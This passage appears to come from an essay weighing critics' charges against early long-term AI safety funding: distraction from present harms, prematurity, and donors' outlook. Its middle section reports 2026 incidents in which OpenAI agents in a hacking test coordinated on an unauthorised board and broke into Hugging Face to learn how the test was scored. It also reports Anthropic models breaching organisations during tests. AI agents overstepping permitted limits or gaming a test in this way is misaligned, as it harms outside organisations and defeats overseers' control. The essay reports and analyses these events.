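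But Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to also examine the hospital guidelines and insurance policies that had shaped the records. They called this "social-systems analysis" and thought it needed law, sociology and anthropology as well as computer science. Software can also cause harm when it works as intended. Chicago used "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting, and a 2016 study they cite found that the maps made police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Better verification would not have settled whether the city should use such a system at all.

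Hernandez also asked how people in power, who set the standards that AI systems would have to meet, could guard against prejudices they had never faced. FLI's second competition gave $250,000 to a project on learning the preferences of different kinds of people. That work is relevant to her concern, but it is very different from studying who gets refused a loan. FLI's grants therefore helped somewhat with present harms but left a real gap.

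Other donors soon put more money into that gap than FLI had awarded in its first competition. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). They called it the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. GeekWire gives the contributions:

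| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | $10 million |
| Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar | $10 million |
| Knight Foundation | $5 million |
| William and Flora Hewlett Foundation | $1 million |
| James Pallotta, an investor | $1 million |

About three-quarters of the fund came from two technology fortunes. Hoffman was also one of OpenAI's original backers, so at least one rich technologist was willing to pay for both kinds of work. The fund came only three months after Crawford and Calo had called on governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying AI's social effects. Nothing in the announcement shows that their article prompted it, but the fund made their complaint about neglect, which was fair at the time, partly out of date.

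MIT Media Lab announced that the fund's first grants went to nine organisations and concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. They totalled $7.6 million, slightly more than the $6.7 million in FLI's 2015 awards. The whole fund was about four times Farquhar's estimate of what organisations spent on long-term AI safety in 2016. That comparison overstates the fund's relative size, because its donors were promising money for more than one round of grants and Farquhar was counting a single year's spending. Two months after the fund was announced, Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI that was larger than the whole fund.

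Work on present harms may still have been short of money. Farquhar left most of that work out of his count, so his figures can't show which field was growing faster. But a shortage would not be evidence that long-term AI safety had drawn money away from present harms. There is no sign that Musk was choosing between long-term AI safety and research on biased advertising. Open Philanthropy was looking for risks of catastrophe that other funders had neglected, so if it had not funded AI safety, it might well have chosen a cause unrelated to AI.

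The grants could also have taken researchers' time away from present harms, which is probably the more plausible loss. Nine promising projects probably depended on the 2015 competition. But even if all nine had drawn researchers away from work on discrimination or surveillance, which is very unlikely, research on present harms would have lost only nine fairly small projects.

Anyone who wanted to correct the neglect of existing harms could have sought money from much larger sources than FLI. One per cent of the US government's unclassified spending on AI research in 2015 was more than FLI gave all its grantees. Calo later urged the government to support social scientific research on AI's effects.

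### Was attention diverted?

Crawford and Calo's article opened by claiming that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that summer, and came away convinced that the field was overlooking how these systems affected people. Hospitals and courts were using AI, but researchers had no agreed way to measure its lasting effects on those people.

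Crawford and Calo described three usual responses to such worries. Companies complied with the law and industry practice, often only after something had gone wrong. Designers consulted likely users about their values, but tended to assume that someone would build the system anyway. Commentators discussed thought experiments, which Crawford and Calo said had dominated the public debate. They thought each response had some value, but that all three together were not enough.

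Crawford and Calo's criticism of thought experiments covered the trolley problem as well as extinction. In the trolley problem, a person must decide whether to redirect a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Commentators were applying it to self-driving cars, but Crawford and Calo objected that it offered little help in deciding whether to invest in such cars rather than public transport, or how safe a car should be before it goes on the road. If the public was spending too much time on hypothetical cases, Musk's grants can explain only part of that.

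The article gives good examples of problems that deserved more study. It doesn't measure how much attention researchers gave them, or show that any researcher had dropped them to work on superintelligence. It mentions an annual meeting on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning as a promising sign, so at least some of the field was moving in the direction the article recommended.

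Calo returned to the argument in December 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a long primer for lawmakers and their advisers. He wrote that giving too much attention to an AI apocalypse "has the potential to distract policymakers" from immediate harms and could discourage investment in research on AI's present social effects. As support, he cited his earlier *Nature* article with Crawford, so this more careful version of the claim added no new evidence.

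Calo thought the strongest argument was opportunity cost, since time and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Too much effort spent on extinction might lead to what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an "AI Policy Winter". Calo still accepted that even a remote chance of human extinction deserved some thought, and called the right amount of attention a difficult policy question in itself. On that point he was fairly close to the people he was criticising, who also wanted some research on the risk at a time when there was very little.

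Calo's account of the policy debate gives some reason to doubt that distraction was severe. Most of his primer deals with issues such as privacy, accountability and job losses, and he wrote that his list covered most of the big policy questions that tended to dominate serious discussion of AI. The Obama White House had also studied AI's effect on employment and recommended a stronger safety net. By Calo's description, superintelligence had not taken over the work of policy specialists, though it may have been getting a lot of newspaper coverage.

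The best direct test of the public's attention was published in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results.

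Reading the catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If talk of extinction distracted people, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. It had plenty of room to fall, because participants were much more worried about those harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and so concern about one problem must reduce concern about another. But a survey participant can worry about two problems without giving anything up, while a legislator has limited time for hearings and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two programmes. Calo was writing about legislators and foundations, whose choices might change even if public concern did not.

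Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage, and a survey taken straight afterwards can't show what people will remember when they vote. Chatbots were familiar by the time of the survey, whereas most people in 2015 had much less experience of AI. The result makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out, that Musk's warnings reduced public concern about discrimination in those years.

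### Was the research premature?

Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning project and taught at Stanford, gave the best-known version of this complaint in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that early February (Garling 2015, *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*), he called the hype about "evil killer robots" an "unnecessary distraction". He wanted government and business leaders to discuss jobs instead, and pointed to the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States whose work self-driving cars might affect.

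Later that month, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. This comparison made the argument famous. If people colonise Mars, it may one day be crowded and polluted, and people may die, but Ng saw no productive way to work on that yet. He thought an AI that turned evil might be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

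Ng's comparison combthe claim that the danger is distant with the claim that nobody yet knows how to work on it. Research might be worth starting early even if the danger is distant, provided that somebody knows how to make progress, but without that knowledge money may achieve little even when the danger is close. Ng's second claim was the stronger one in 2015, because much of the work on superintelligence was still theoretical and concerned systems unlike any that existed.

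Ng was less hostile to the research than people who quote the line may suppose. When he repeated it at a conference in March 2016, Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he did not object to people starting committees to study the subject but did not want to be on one. That is compatible with a donor paying other people to study it. By March 2017 his tone had hardened. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported him as saying that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the loss of jobs, which is a stronger charge than bad timing because it accuses somebody of hiding a problem.

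Ng told both interviewers that greater intelligence would not make software sentient, but this part of his argument didn't address Bostrom's paperclip story, in which the AI doesn't need to be conscious or to hate anyone. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he applied the comparison to superintelligence instead, though he still called it "evil", and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

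The Mars example also favors his side, because overpopulation builds up over generations and settlers would have time to see it coming and respond. Bostrom worried that AI might improve so quickly that nobody would get a second attempt. The comparison assumes Bostrom was wrong about this, but whether he was is a large part of the disagreement.

In late 2016, an exchange in *MIT Technology Review* added survey figures to the dispute about dates. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, had asked experts when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of respondents chose "more than 25 years". He described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

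Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat to humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey, yet he was one of the most prominent people warning about the risk. Bostrom also thought that superintelligence might well take longer than many experts expected. Dafoe and Russell argued that a catastrophe can be worth preparing for even if it is decades away, as most people accept about climate change.

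Dafoe and Russell also noted that three-quarters of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence to arrive at some point. Only about 7.5% expected it within 25 years. So the survey supported Etzioni's view that few experts thought superintelligence was close, but it couldn't show that they thought the problem could wait.

They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That is a better question, but it groups merely bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it's impossible to tell from the figure how many respondents feared extinction.

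Their other argument was that eminent scientists are poor judges of when something will become possible. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that confident denials can quickly prove wrong, but experts have also promised technologies that they never delivered. It supports spending some money on preparation but doesn't help decide how much.

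In a friendly reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that scientists should judge the risk from data. He left the remaining disagreements to be settled over time.

Calo's more specific objection to the paperclip story was that it needed a machine primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity, a combination he found unlikely. Defenders could answer with Bostrom's point that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. In 2017 neither side could point to a real system that was both highly capable and fixated on the wrong goal.

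There are better examples now. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and were not supposed to attack anyone outside it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the incident in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

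Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models, like OpenAI's agents, had breached real organisations. The models breached three during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These incidents came only eleven years after Ng's interviews and are hard to reconcile with the idea that controlling AI was a problem for later centuries. The agents did not have to be conscious or evil to do something their developers had not allowed, and those that attacked Hugging Face were skilled enough to break into a company in order to learn about a score. That is at least a modest version of the combination Calo found unlikely. The incidents also make the line between present harms and long-term AI safety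 less clear, because a problem researchers had treated as a future one was now damaging organisations.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Breaking into one company, or even several, is far easier than overpowering everyone. The agents at OpenAI were already in a hacking test, so they were using skills the test was meant to bring out. Trying to understand a scoring system is also very different from trying to seize resources or get rid of people. Human error clearly contributed to Anthropic's cases. People also found out about the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed it within days, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July and moved to contain them. Someone who thought in 2015 that extinction was very unlikely could still think so.

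The incidents also don't show that the 2015 grants were well spent. FLI was right that the control of capable AI would matter fairly soon, but few of its first projects dealt with deep learning. Ng's doubt that anyone could do productive work so early is therefore easier to defend than his predictions about timing. The research on safe interruption and on learning human goals at least addressed the right kind of failure, but a separate study would be needed to show whether it affected the systems companies later built.

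### The charge since 2023

The distraction argument returned much more strongly in 2023, after chatbots had made AI a subject of everyday politics. That May, many researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They argued that people would misuse AI to cause great harm long before any AI system caused such harm by itself.

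Lazar and colleagues also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once, and that if the danger depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, inequality and the abuse of power should come first. This leaves out a third possibility, that the danger is some years away and preparing for it also takes some years. The events of 2026 make that possibility easier to believe. But Lazar and colleagues wanted only to stop the subject from dominating, not to drop it, and they recommended institutions that could deal with existing risks and respond to new ones.

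AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made a more philosophical version of the case in September 2025. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, aimed it at effective altruism and at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They object to a calculation called expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion people may live in the future. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then counts, on average, as saving a million lives:

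$$10^{12} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{6}$$

Very few projects for people alive today could compete with that, even if the one in a million is little more than a guess. Loi and colleagues point out that such probabilities come from experts' personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They also object that the method doesn't give proper weight to rights and dignity. They suggest it may overlook slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that weaken democracy until governments can't cooperate against other threats, but admit that this would need empirical research.

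A donor who relied entirely on such calculations could end up ignoring present harms, but this criticism fits later years better than the 2015 competition, which funded a mix of subjects. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That is about 50 times the value of FLI's first awards.

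Even so, a large total for one cause is not evidence of a loss to another. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms. The two sums cover different periods, so they can't show which cause was gaining. They suggest that money for both had grown a great deal since 2017, when $27 million for the ethics and governance of AI was big news.

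Loi and colleagues have stronger evidence on access to legislators. In 2022, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. A survey of the public would not detect this kind of influence. But to show that it distracted anyone, a critic would have to find a hearing or bill on present harms that the Senate dropped as a result.

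The evidence from government action in 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, which suggests that concern about extinction had not crowded out everything else. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, was much narrower. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, and only one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour may have been sensible, but it left people who worked on present harms with a small part of a very prominent meeting.

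## Did the fear reflect the outlook of the people paying?

The donors' background probably helps explain why they funded research on superintelligence and not something else, but it is poor evidence about whether the danger is real. Between 2015 and 2017, four writers argued in different ways that technologists feared superintelligence because of who they were. Their argument is weakest where it uses the origin of the fear to judge whether the fear is correct. Its factual premise is also doubtful, because many AI researchers who weren't rich took the risk seriously, and two of the industry's richest men, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, argued about it publicly in July 2017. The critics made a better point about power, which is that rich people can fund research into their private worries without persuading anyone else. The assumptions that donors shared therefore needed outside checks.

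### Matthews on computer scientists

Dylan Matthews, a journalist who admired effective altruism for its work on global health, went to the movement's conference at Google's campus in Mountain View in the summer of 2015. Musk, Bostrom and Russell sat on the main panel, which discussed AI, and several people told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, August 2015), he praised the movement for insisting on evidence and for taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he also called it "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' class position and interests.

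His best-known line was that computer science majors had persuaded each other that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He admitted that he might be overgeneralising. In another passage, which Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) quotes in order to dispute it, he wrote that the movement had a "demographic problem" that contributed to "intellectual blinders" and so to its obsession with AI. (He had a separate objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, which Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, reprinted.)

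Matthews treated two explanations as one. People may have believed in the risk out of self-interest, since a profession gains status if its work turns out to be the most important in the world, or because their training had taught them to notice that kind of problem. The second explanation is more plausible. A programmer who wanted money in 2015 could earn far more at a technology company than at a small safety institute, so self-interest would have favoured the belief, which many effective altruists did hold, that the best way to help was to get rich and give some of the money away.

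Ryan Carey, another follower of the movement, answered that Matthews's reasoning let critics dismiss anyone who worried about AI, as uninformed if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. He also pointed to the backgrounds of leading figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had originally wanted to build AI and then turned to making it safe. Bostrom had started as a philosopher. Russell was already an AI professor when he came to take the problem seriously during a sabbatical. Carey thought they had overcome their biases, but three biographies are not much evidence about the many software engineers at the conference.

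Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, addressed the history that December in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin, 2015). He wrote that the early adherents were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across disciplines. He himself was studying genetics and economics when he began to worry, and in his experience computer scientists had been relatively slow to agree. He also doubted that the belief was flattering, because most of the early believers saw no clear solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one. The belief made many of them feel anxious rather than heroic. Almost everyone he knew who worried about AI had first expected to be useful in some other cause, such as poverty or factory farming, so they hadn't needed AI to give them a purpose.

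Wiblin then imagined the reverse case, in which chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors feared AI while computer scientists were calm. Nobody would find the fear more convincing then. A critic who dismisses both experts and outsiders would not accept a warning from anyone. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons, guessing that people close to the physics had raised the alarm first because nobody else knew enough to.

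This is a good reply to the idea that expertise counts against a belief, but it doesn't fully answer Matthews. His observation and Wiblin's history can both be true, since philosophers may have developed an idea that software workers later found unusually attractive. Wiblin relied on his own memory of a small community, and neither man offered figures on what its members had studied.

The grants only partly fit Matthews's line. Computer scientists received more than half of FLI's 2015 awards, but the largest went to a policy centre led by a philosopher. The movement as a whole had not shifted to AI by 2015 either. Just before the AI panel, the conference heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving towards education, development and renewable energy.

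### Cegłowski on believers who copy the machine

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, gave a comic version of the charge in a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, which he published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He distinguishes two ways of judging a strange claim. Suppose people in robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means examining their arguments, which may be clever enough to persuade. Taking the outside view means noticing that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concluding that they belong to a cult, whatever their arguments.

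Cegłowski argued from both the inside and outside views. From the inside, he objected that intelligence has no clear definition and may not be something anyone can increase without limit. He gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who was far cleverer than his cat but couldn't talk it into a carrier. He also argued that a complex mind would probably have complex motives, so a paperclip machine might write poems about paperclips instead of conquering the universe. And the successful AI of 2016 relied on fairly simple neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, with no obvious part that a program could keep rewriting until it became a genius.

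These arguments concern AI itself, and a reader can assess them without knowing who believes them. Some now look weak, such as the argument that a rich inner life would distract an intelligent system from a narrow goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a test score, and as far as anyone could tell, they had no inner life that distracted them from it. Other arguments are still open, particularly over how much one very intelligent system could do without the help of a whole civilisation.

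Cegłowski argued that the belief was bad for the people who held it. He called the worst effect "AI cosplay". Bostrom had listed six abilities an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and making money. Cegłowski thought AI believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the same list. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had co-founded OpenAI ten months earlier. Altman had teams working on how to reinvent cities and, according to Cegłowski, was secretly trying to influence that year's election. Cegłowski compared such people to nine-year-olds who camp in the garden, shine torches inside their tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster.

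Cegłowski argued that ambitious people imagine a ruthless machine because they are ruthless, and then behave more ruthlessly because they expect the machine. His evidence was Altman and a general impression of Silicon Valley, which isn't enough to establish either claim. Successful executives in any industry also plan, persuade people and make money, so these habits don't distinguish believers in superintelligence from everyone else who runs a large company. The second claim is still worth taking seriously, because somebody who thinks that the fate of humanity depends on building superintelligence first has an unusually good excuse for seizing power, even if the danger is real.

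Cegłowski's opening example supports his opponents' case more than he may have intended. Before the first atomic test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. It sounded like science fiction, but they did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Los Alamos was a remote compound full of strange and brilliant people, so the outside view, which judges an idea by the people who hold it, would not have helped much. Cegłowski's point was that the physicists understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody understands minds. That is as much a reason to distrust confident reassurance as to distrust confident predictions of doom.

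### O'Neil on whose future it is

In a 2017 essay in Boston Review, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of unfair algorithms, asked whose interests each kind of prediction served. She defined a futurist as anyone who spends serious time on theories about society's future. According to an extract from the Center for Genetics and Society, she thought the movement deserved attention because it was backed by money, influence, political power and access to the algorithms that increasingly govern people's lives.

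O'Neil sorted futurists into four groups, in a passage that e-flux Conversations' *Know Thy Futurist* reprints. She grouped them by whether they believe in a singularity, a moment when technology improves so fast that it changes the nature of existence, and whether they are excited or frightened. She thought that comparing the groups would reveal their values, their audiences and "what product they are peddling".

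| | Excited | Frightened |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a singularity | Ray Kurzweil and others who hope to augment intelligence and live forever | People who fear superintelligence |
| Does not | Enthusiasts for new gadgets and cryptocurrency | Critics of biased algorithms |

She sympathised with the critics of biased algorithms, most of whom, she said, were women, gay men and people of colour. She wrote that members of Kurzweil's group would happily put hardware in their brains because, as white men, they had "never been oppressed". Kate Crawford had similarly suggested in 2016 that affluent white men feared a future machine because present ones rarely hurt them.

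In a furious post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander complained that O'Neil described everyone's class, race and sex but never asked whether their predictions were true. He also pointed out that Musk thought superintelligence might destroy humanity, which should have put him in the frightened group, but O'Neil moved him to the excited group because he was an "enormously rich and powerful entrepreneur". If a person's wealth can override their beliefs when they are assigned to a group, the groups can't show that wealthy people believe different things.

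Alexander thought that the groups overlapped anyway. FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, whose organisers mainly cared about the distant future, invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and produced principles that covered both subjects. Jed McCaleb, who founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, gave $500,000 to MIRI, so an enthusiast for cryptocurrency was paying people to worry about superintelligence. (It also added one more technology fortune to the list of donors.)

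O'Neil claimed that the average person would see no difference between a singularity and a world where automated decisions already secretly put them at a disadvantage. Alexander replied that the average person would certainly notice being dead. He was right about the literal claim, because extinction would kill poor people as surely as rich ones. But someone refused a loan by an algorithm is harmed now, while research to prevent extinction helps only if the danger exists and the research works. Donors who never face harms like the refused loan may well give them too little weight. O'Neil's question about donors' outlook is therefore useful for judging priorities, though it can't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

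### Chiang on executives and their firms

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the charge in December 2017 in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017). The essay began with Musk, who had told American state governors that summer that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Musk's example was an AI that picks strawberries. As it improves itself, it decides that the way to pick the most strawberries is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields.

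Chiang thought that technologists found this plausible because they already knew companies that behaved that way. A start-up tries to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and become a monopoly, with little thought for the consequences. Uber wanted drivers with newer cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang argued that superintelligence was so poorly defined that people could just as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems too abstract for humans. Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism" instead, and its capitalists had created "a devil in their own image", a phrase that Salon (2017) highlighted.

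Chiang rejected the more cynical theory that technology companies were spreading fear to distract the public from how they made their money. He wrote that Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from such a trick, was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang believed the fears were probably genuine, but that this didn't mean they "reflect a real threat". His own concern was the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

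Alexander answered him too, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble hypothetical AI systems, because both are optimisers that pursue one measurable goal and neglect whatever it leaves out. But he argued that this resemblance can't show that such AI is imaginary, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star doesn't show that fusion plants are impossible. As a psychiatrist, he was also wary of attributing the fear to projection, because therapists who are quick to accuse patients of projecting their own feelings onto others sometimes discover that the patient was describing a real abuser.

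Chiang's comparison supports the worry about badly specified goals. He was puzzled that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. He called the ability to do this "insight" and said that companies lack it too. Yet the people inside a company have insight. They can see that a product is harming its users, and they often carry on because the company rewards them for growth. If an organisation of human beings, subject to laws, can pursue the wrong goal while many of its members know better, then intelligence alone won't protect anyone from a machine with the wrong goal. Chiang found it ironic to hope for friendly AI when society had failed to make Facebook's and Amazon's goals fit the public good. That failure is a reason to expect the same difficulty with AI, especially when similar companies are building it.

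Chiang was writing mainly about capitalism. Several of Alexander's readers pointed out that someone can accept everything Chiang says about companies and still fear AI. Chiang's essay persuasively explains why the strawberry story appealed to executives, and it makes a strong case for regulating them. His only mistake is treating that explanation as a reason to doubt the threat from AI.

### From the origin of a belief to its truth

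Matthews, Cegłowski, O'Neil and Chiang disagreed about what in the technologists' lives had caused the fear. Their shared reasoning, in its most ambitious form, goes like this:

1. The people who fear superintelligence, and pay for research on it, are mostly prosperous technologists.
2. Something about such people (their training, ambitions, safety from ordinary harms or experience of business) would make them fear it whether or not it was dangerous.
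3. Their fear is therefore poor evidence that it is dangerous.
4. Therefore it isn't dangerous, or at least doesn't deserve the money.

None of the four stated the argument this baldly, and Cegłowski also gave separate arguments about AI. The first two steps are factual claims that need evidence. If they are true, the third step is reasonable. The move to the fourth is a genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

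A little probability makes the mistake easier to see. Let D be the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, and B the fact that technologists believe it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

$$\frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(\text{not } D \mid B)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(B \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely technologists would be to hold the belief if it were true with how likely they would be to hold it if it were false. If the critics are completely right, and technologists would have been equally afraid in either case, the fraction is 1. A person who thought the danger 5% likely before learning about the technologists' fear should then still think it 5% likely afterwards. The critics' argument can give people a reason to disregard the technologists' opinion, but not to lower their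 estimate below where it started.

Many people in 2015 couldn't assess Bostrom's arguments and took them seriously because Musk and other impressive people did. If Musk and the others shared a bias, people who had relied on their opinion should return to their earlier estimate of the risk. People who had worked through the arguments themselves would have less reason to change their estimate. Alexander made the same point using Hollywood as an example. Film stars warn about global warming, and Hollywood has behaved disgracefully in other ways, but nobody sensible tries to learn about the climate from the film stars' characters.

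The origin of the fear is also fair evidence about a donor's decisions. A foundation that chooses between causes has to guess how likely a disaster is and whether research would help. Others can't easily check those guesses, and for long-term AI safety there was almost no track record to check them against. If the people guessing have similar training, friends and reading, agreement among ten of them may be little more evidence than the opinion of one, because the same mistake could have misled them all. A donor can also go on misjudging a risk for years, because it doesn't lose customers the way a company that misjudges its market eventually does.

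Musk needed nobody's approval to give $10 million. FLI's outside review was a check on individual projects, but not on the choice of subject. Open Philanthropy's disclosures at least let outsiders see where a shared bias might have entered. None of this implies that the donors chose badly, but it does mean they should have sought out reviewers who doubted the whole premise, and a critic could ask for that without committing a fallacy.

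### Was the fear peculiar to the rich?

Most of the new money for work on superintelligence came from the technology industry, but the fear began outside it, which makes the critics' explanation look weaker. Alexander pointed out that the modern argument came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the Silicon Valley tycoons did. The Leverhulme Trust, whose money came from soap, paid for a research centre in 2015.

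A 2016 survey of AI researchers provides a larger test. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues contacted people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied, about a fifth. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AI better than humans at every task would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only about one in eight wanted it to give less.

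Grace and a larger team repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Chatbots had made people think harder about AI by then, so of the two surveys, only the 2016 one can show what researchers believed in 2015. Its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only billionaires and their friends took the risk seriously.

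Most of the researchers contacted in 2016 did not reply, and those with strong views about the future may have been more likely to respond. A median of 5% also means that most respondents thought a catastrophe unlikely, so the surveys support paying for some research more clearly than they support Musk's alarm. The answers count against Chiang's explanation, because few of the AI researchers had ever run a ruthless company. They don't count against Matthews's, because AI researchers are themselves technologists, often well paid, and surveying them can't show that the fear was unrelated to working with computers.

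The general public would be a better comparison on that point, and evidence about public opinion gives the critics some support. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, Americans and Britons were considerably more worried about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe. The donors' priorities were therefore unusual, even if others shared their fear.

Billionaires also disagreed among themselves. In July 2017, shortly after Musk's warning to the governors, Zuckerberg said in a live Facebook Q&A that promoting doomsday scenarios about AI was "pretty irresponsible". He expected the technology to save lives, for example by diagnosing disease and preventing car accidents. Two days later, Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

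Their quarrel is a problem for Chiang's argument in particular. Facebook was one of his main examples of a company that pursued growth at everyone else's expense, so by his reasoning Zuckerberg, its chief executive, should have been especially likely to imagine a machine that did the same, but he wasn't worried. Dustin Moskovitz, who had founded Facebook with him and made his fortune from the same shares, was funding much of the research through Open Philanthropy. They are only one pair, and other differences between them may matter more, but the contrast suggests that running or owning such a company doesn't determine what a person thinks about superintelligence.

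Zuckerberg also had an obvious interest in his own view, because his company was investing heavily in AI and public fear might bring regulation. Anyone who explains Musk's fear by his position should explain Zuckerberg's optimism the same way. The two explanations then cancel out, and the dispute has to be settled by arguments about AI. Money did affect what people could do about their fear, since a worried billionaire could pay for 37 research teams where a worried graduate student might have written a blog post.

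### Becker's book and Matthews's change of mind

The critique became more prominent as the movement grew richer. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), Matthews observed that the movement had not seemed worth attacking when it was a small group of philosophy enthusiasts giving away modest incomes, but it did once it became a multi-billion-dollar network that hoped to influence American politics.

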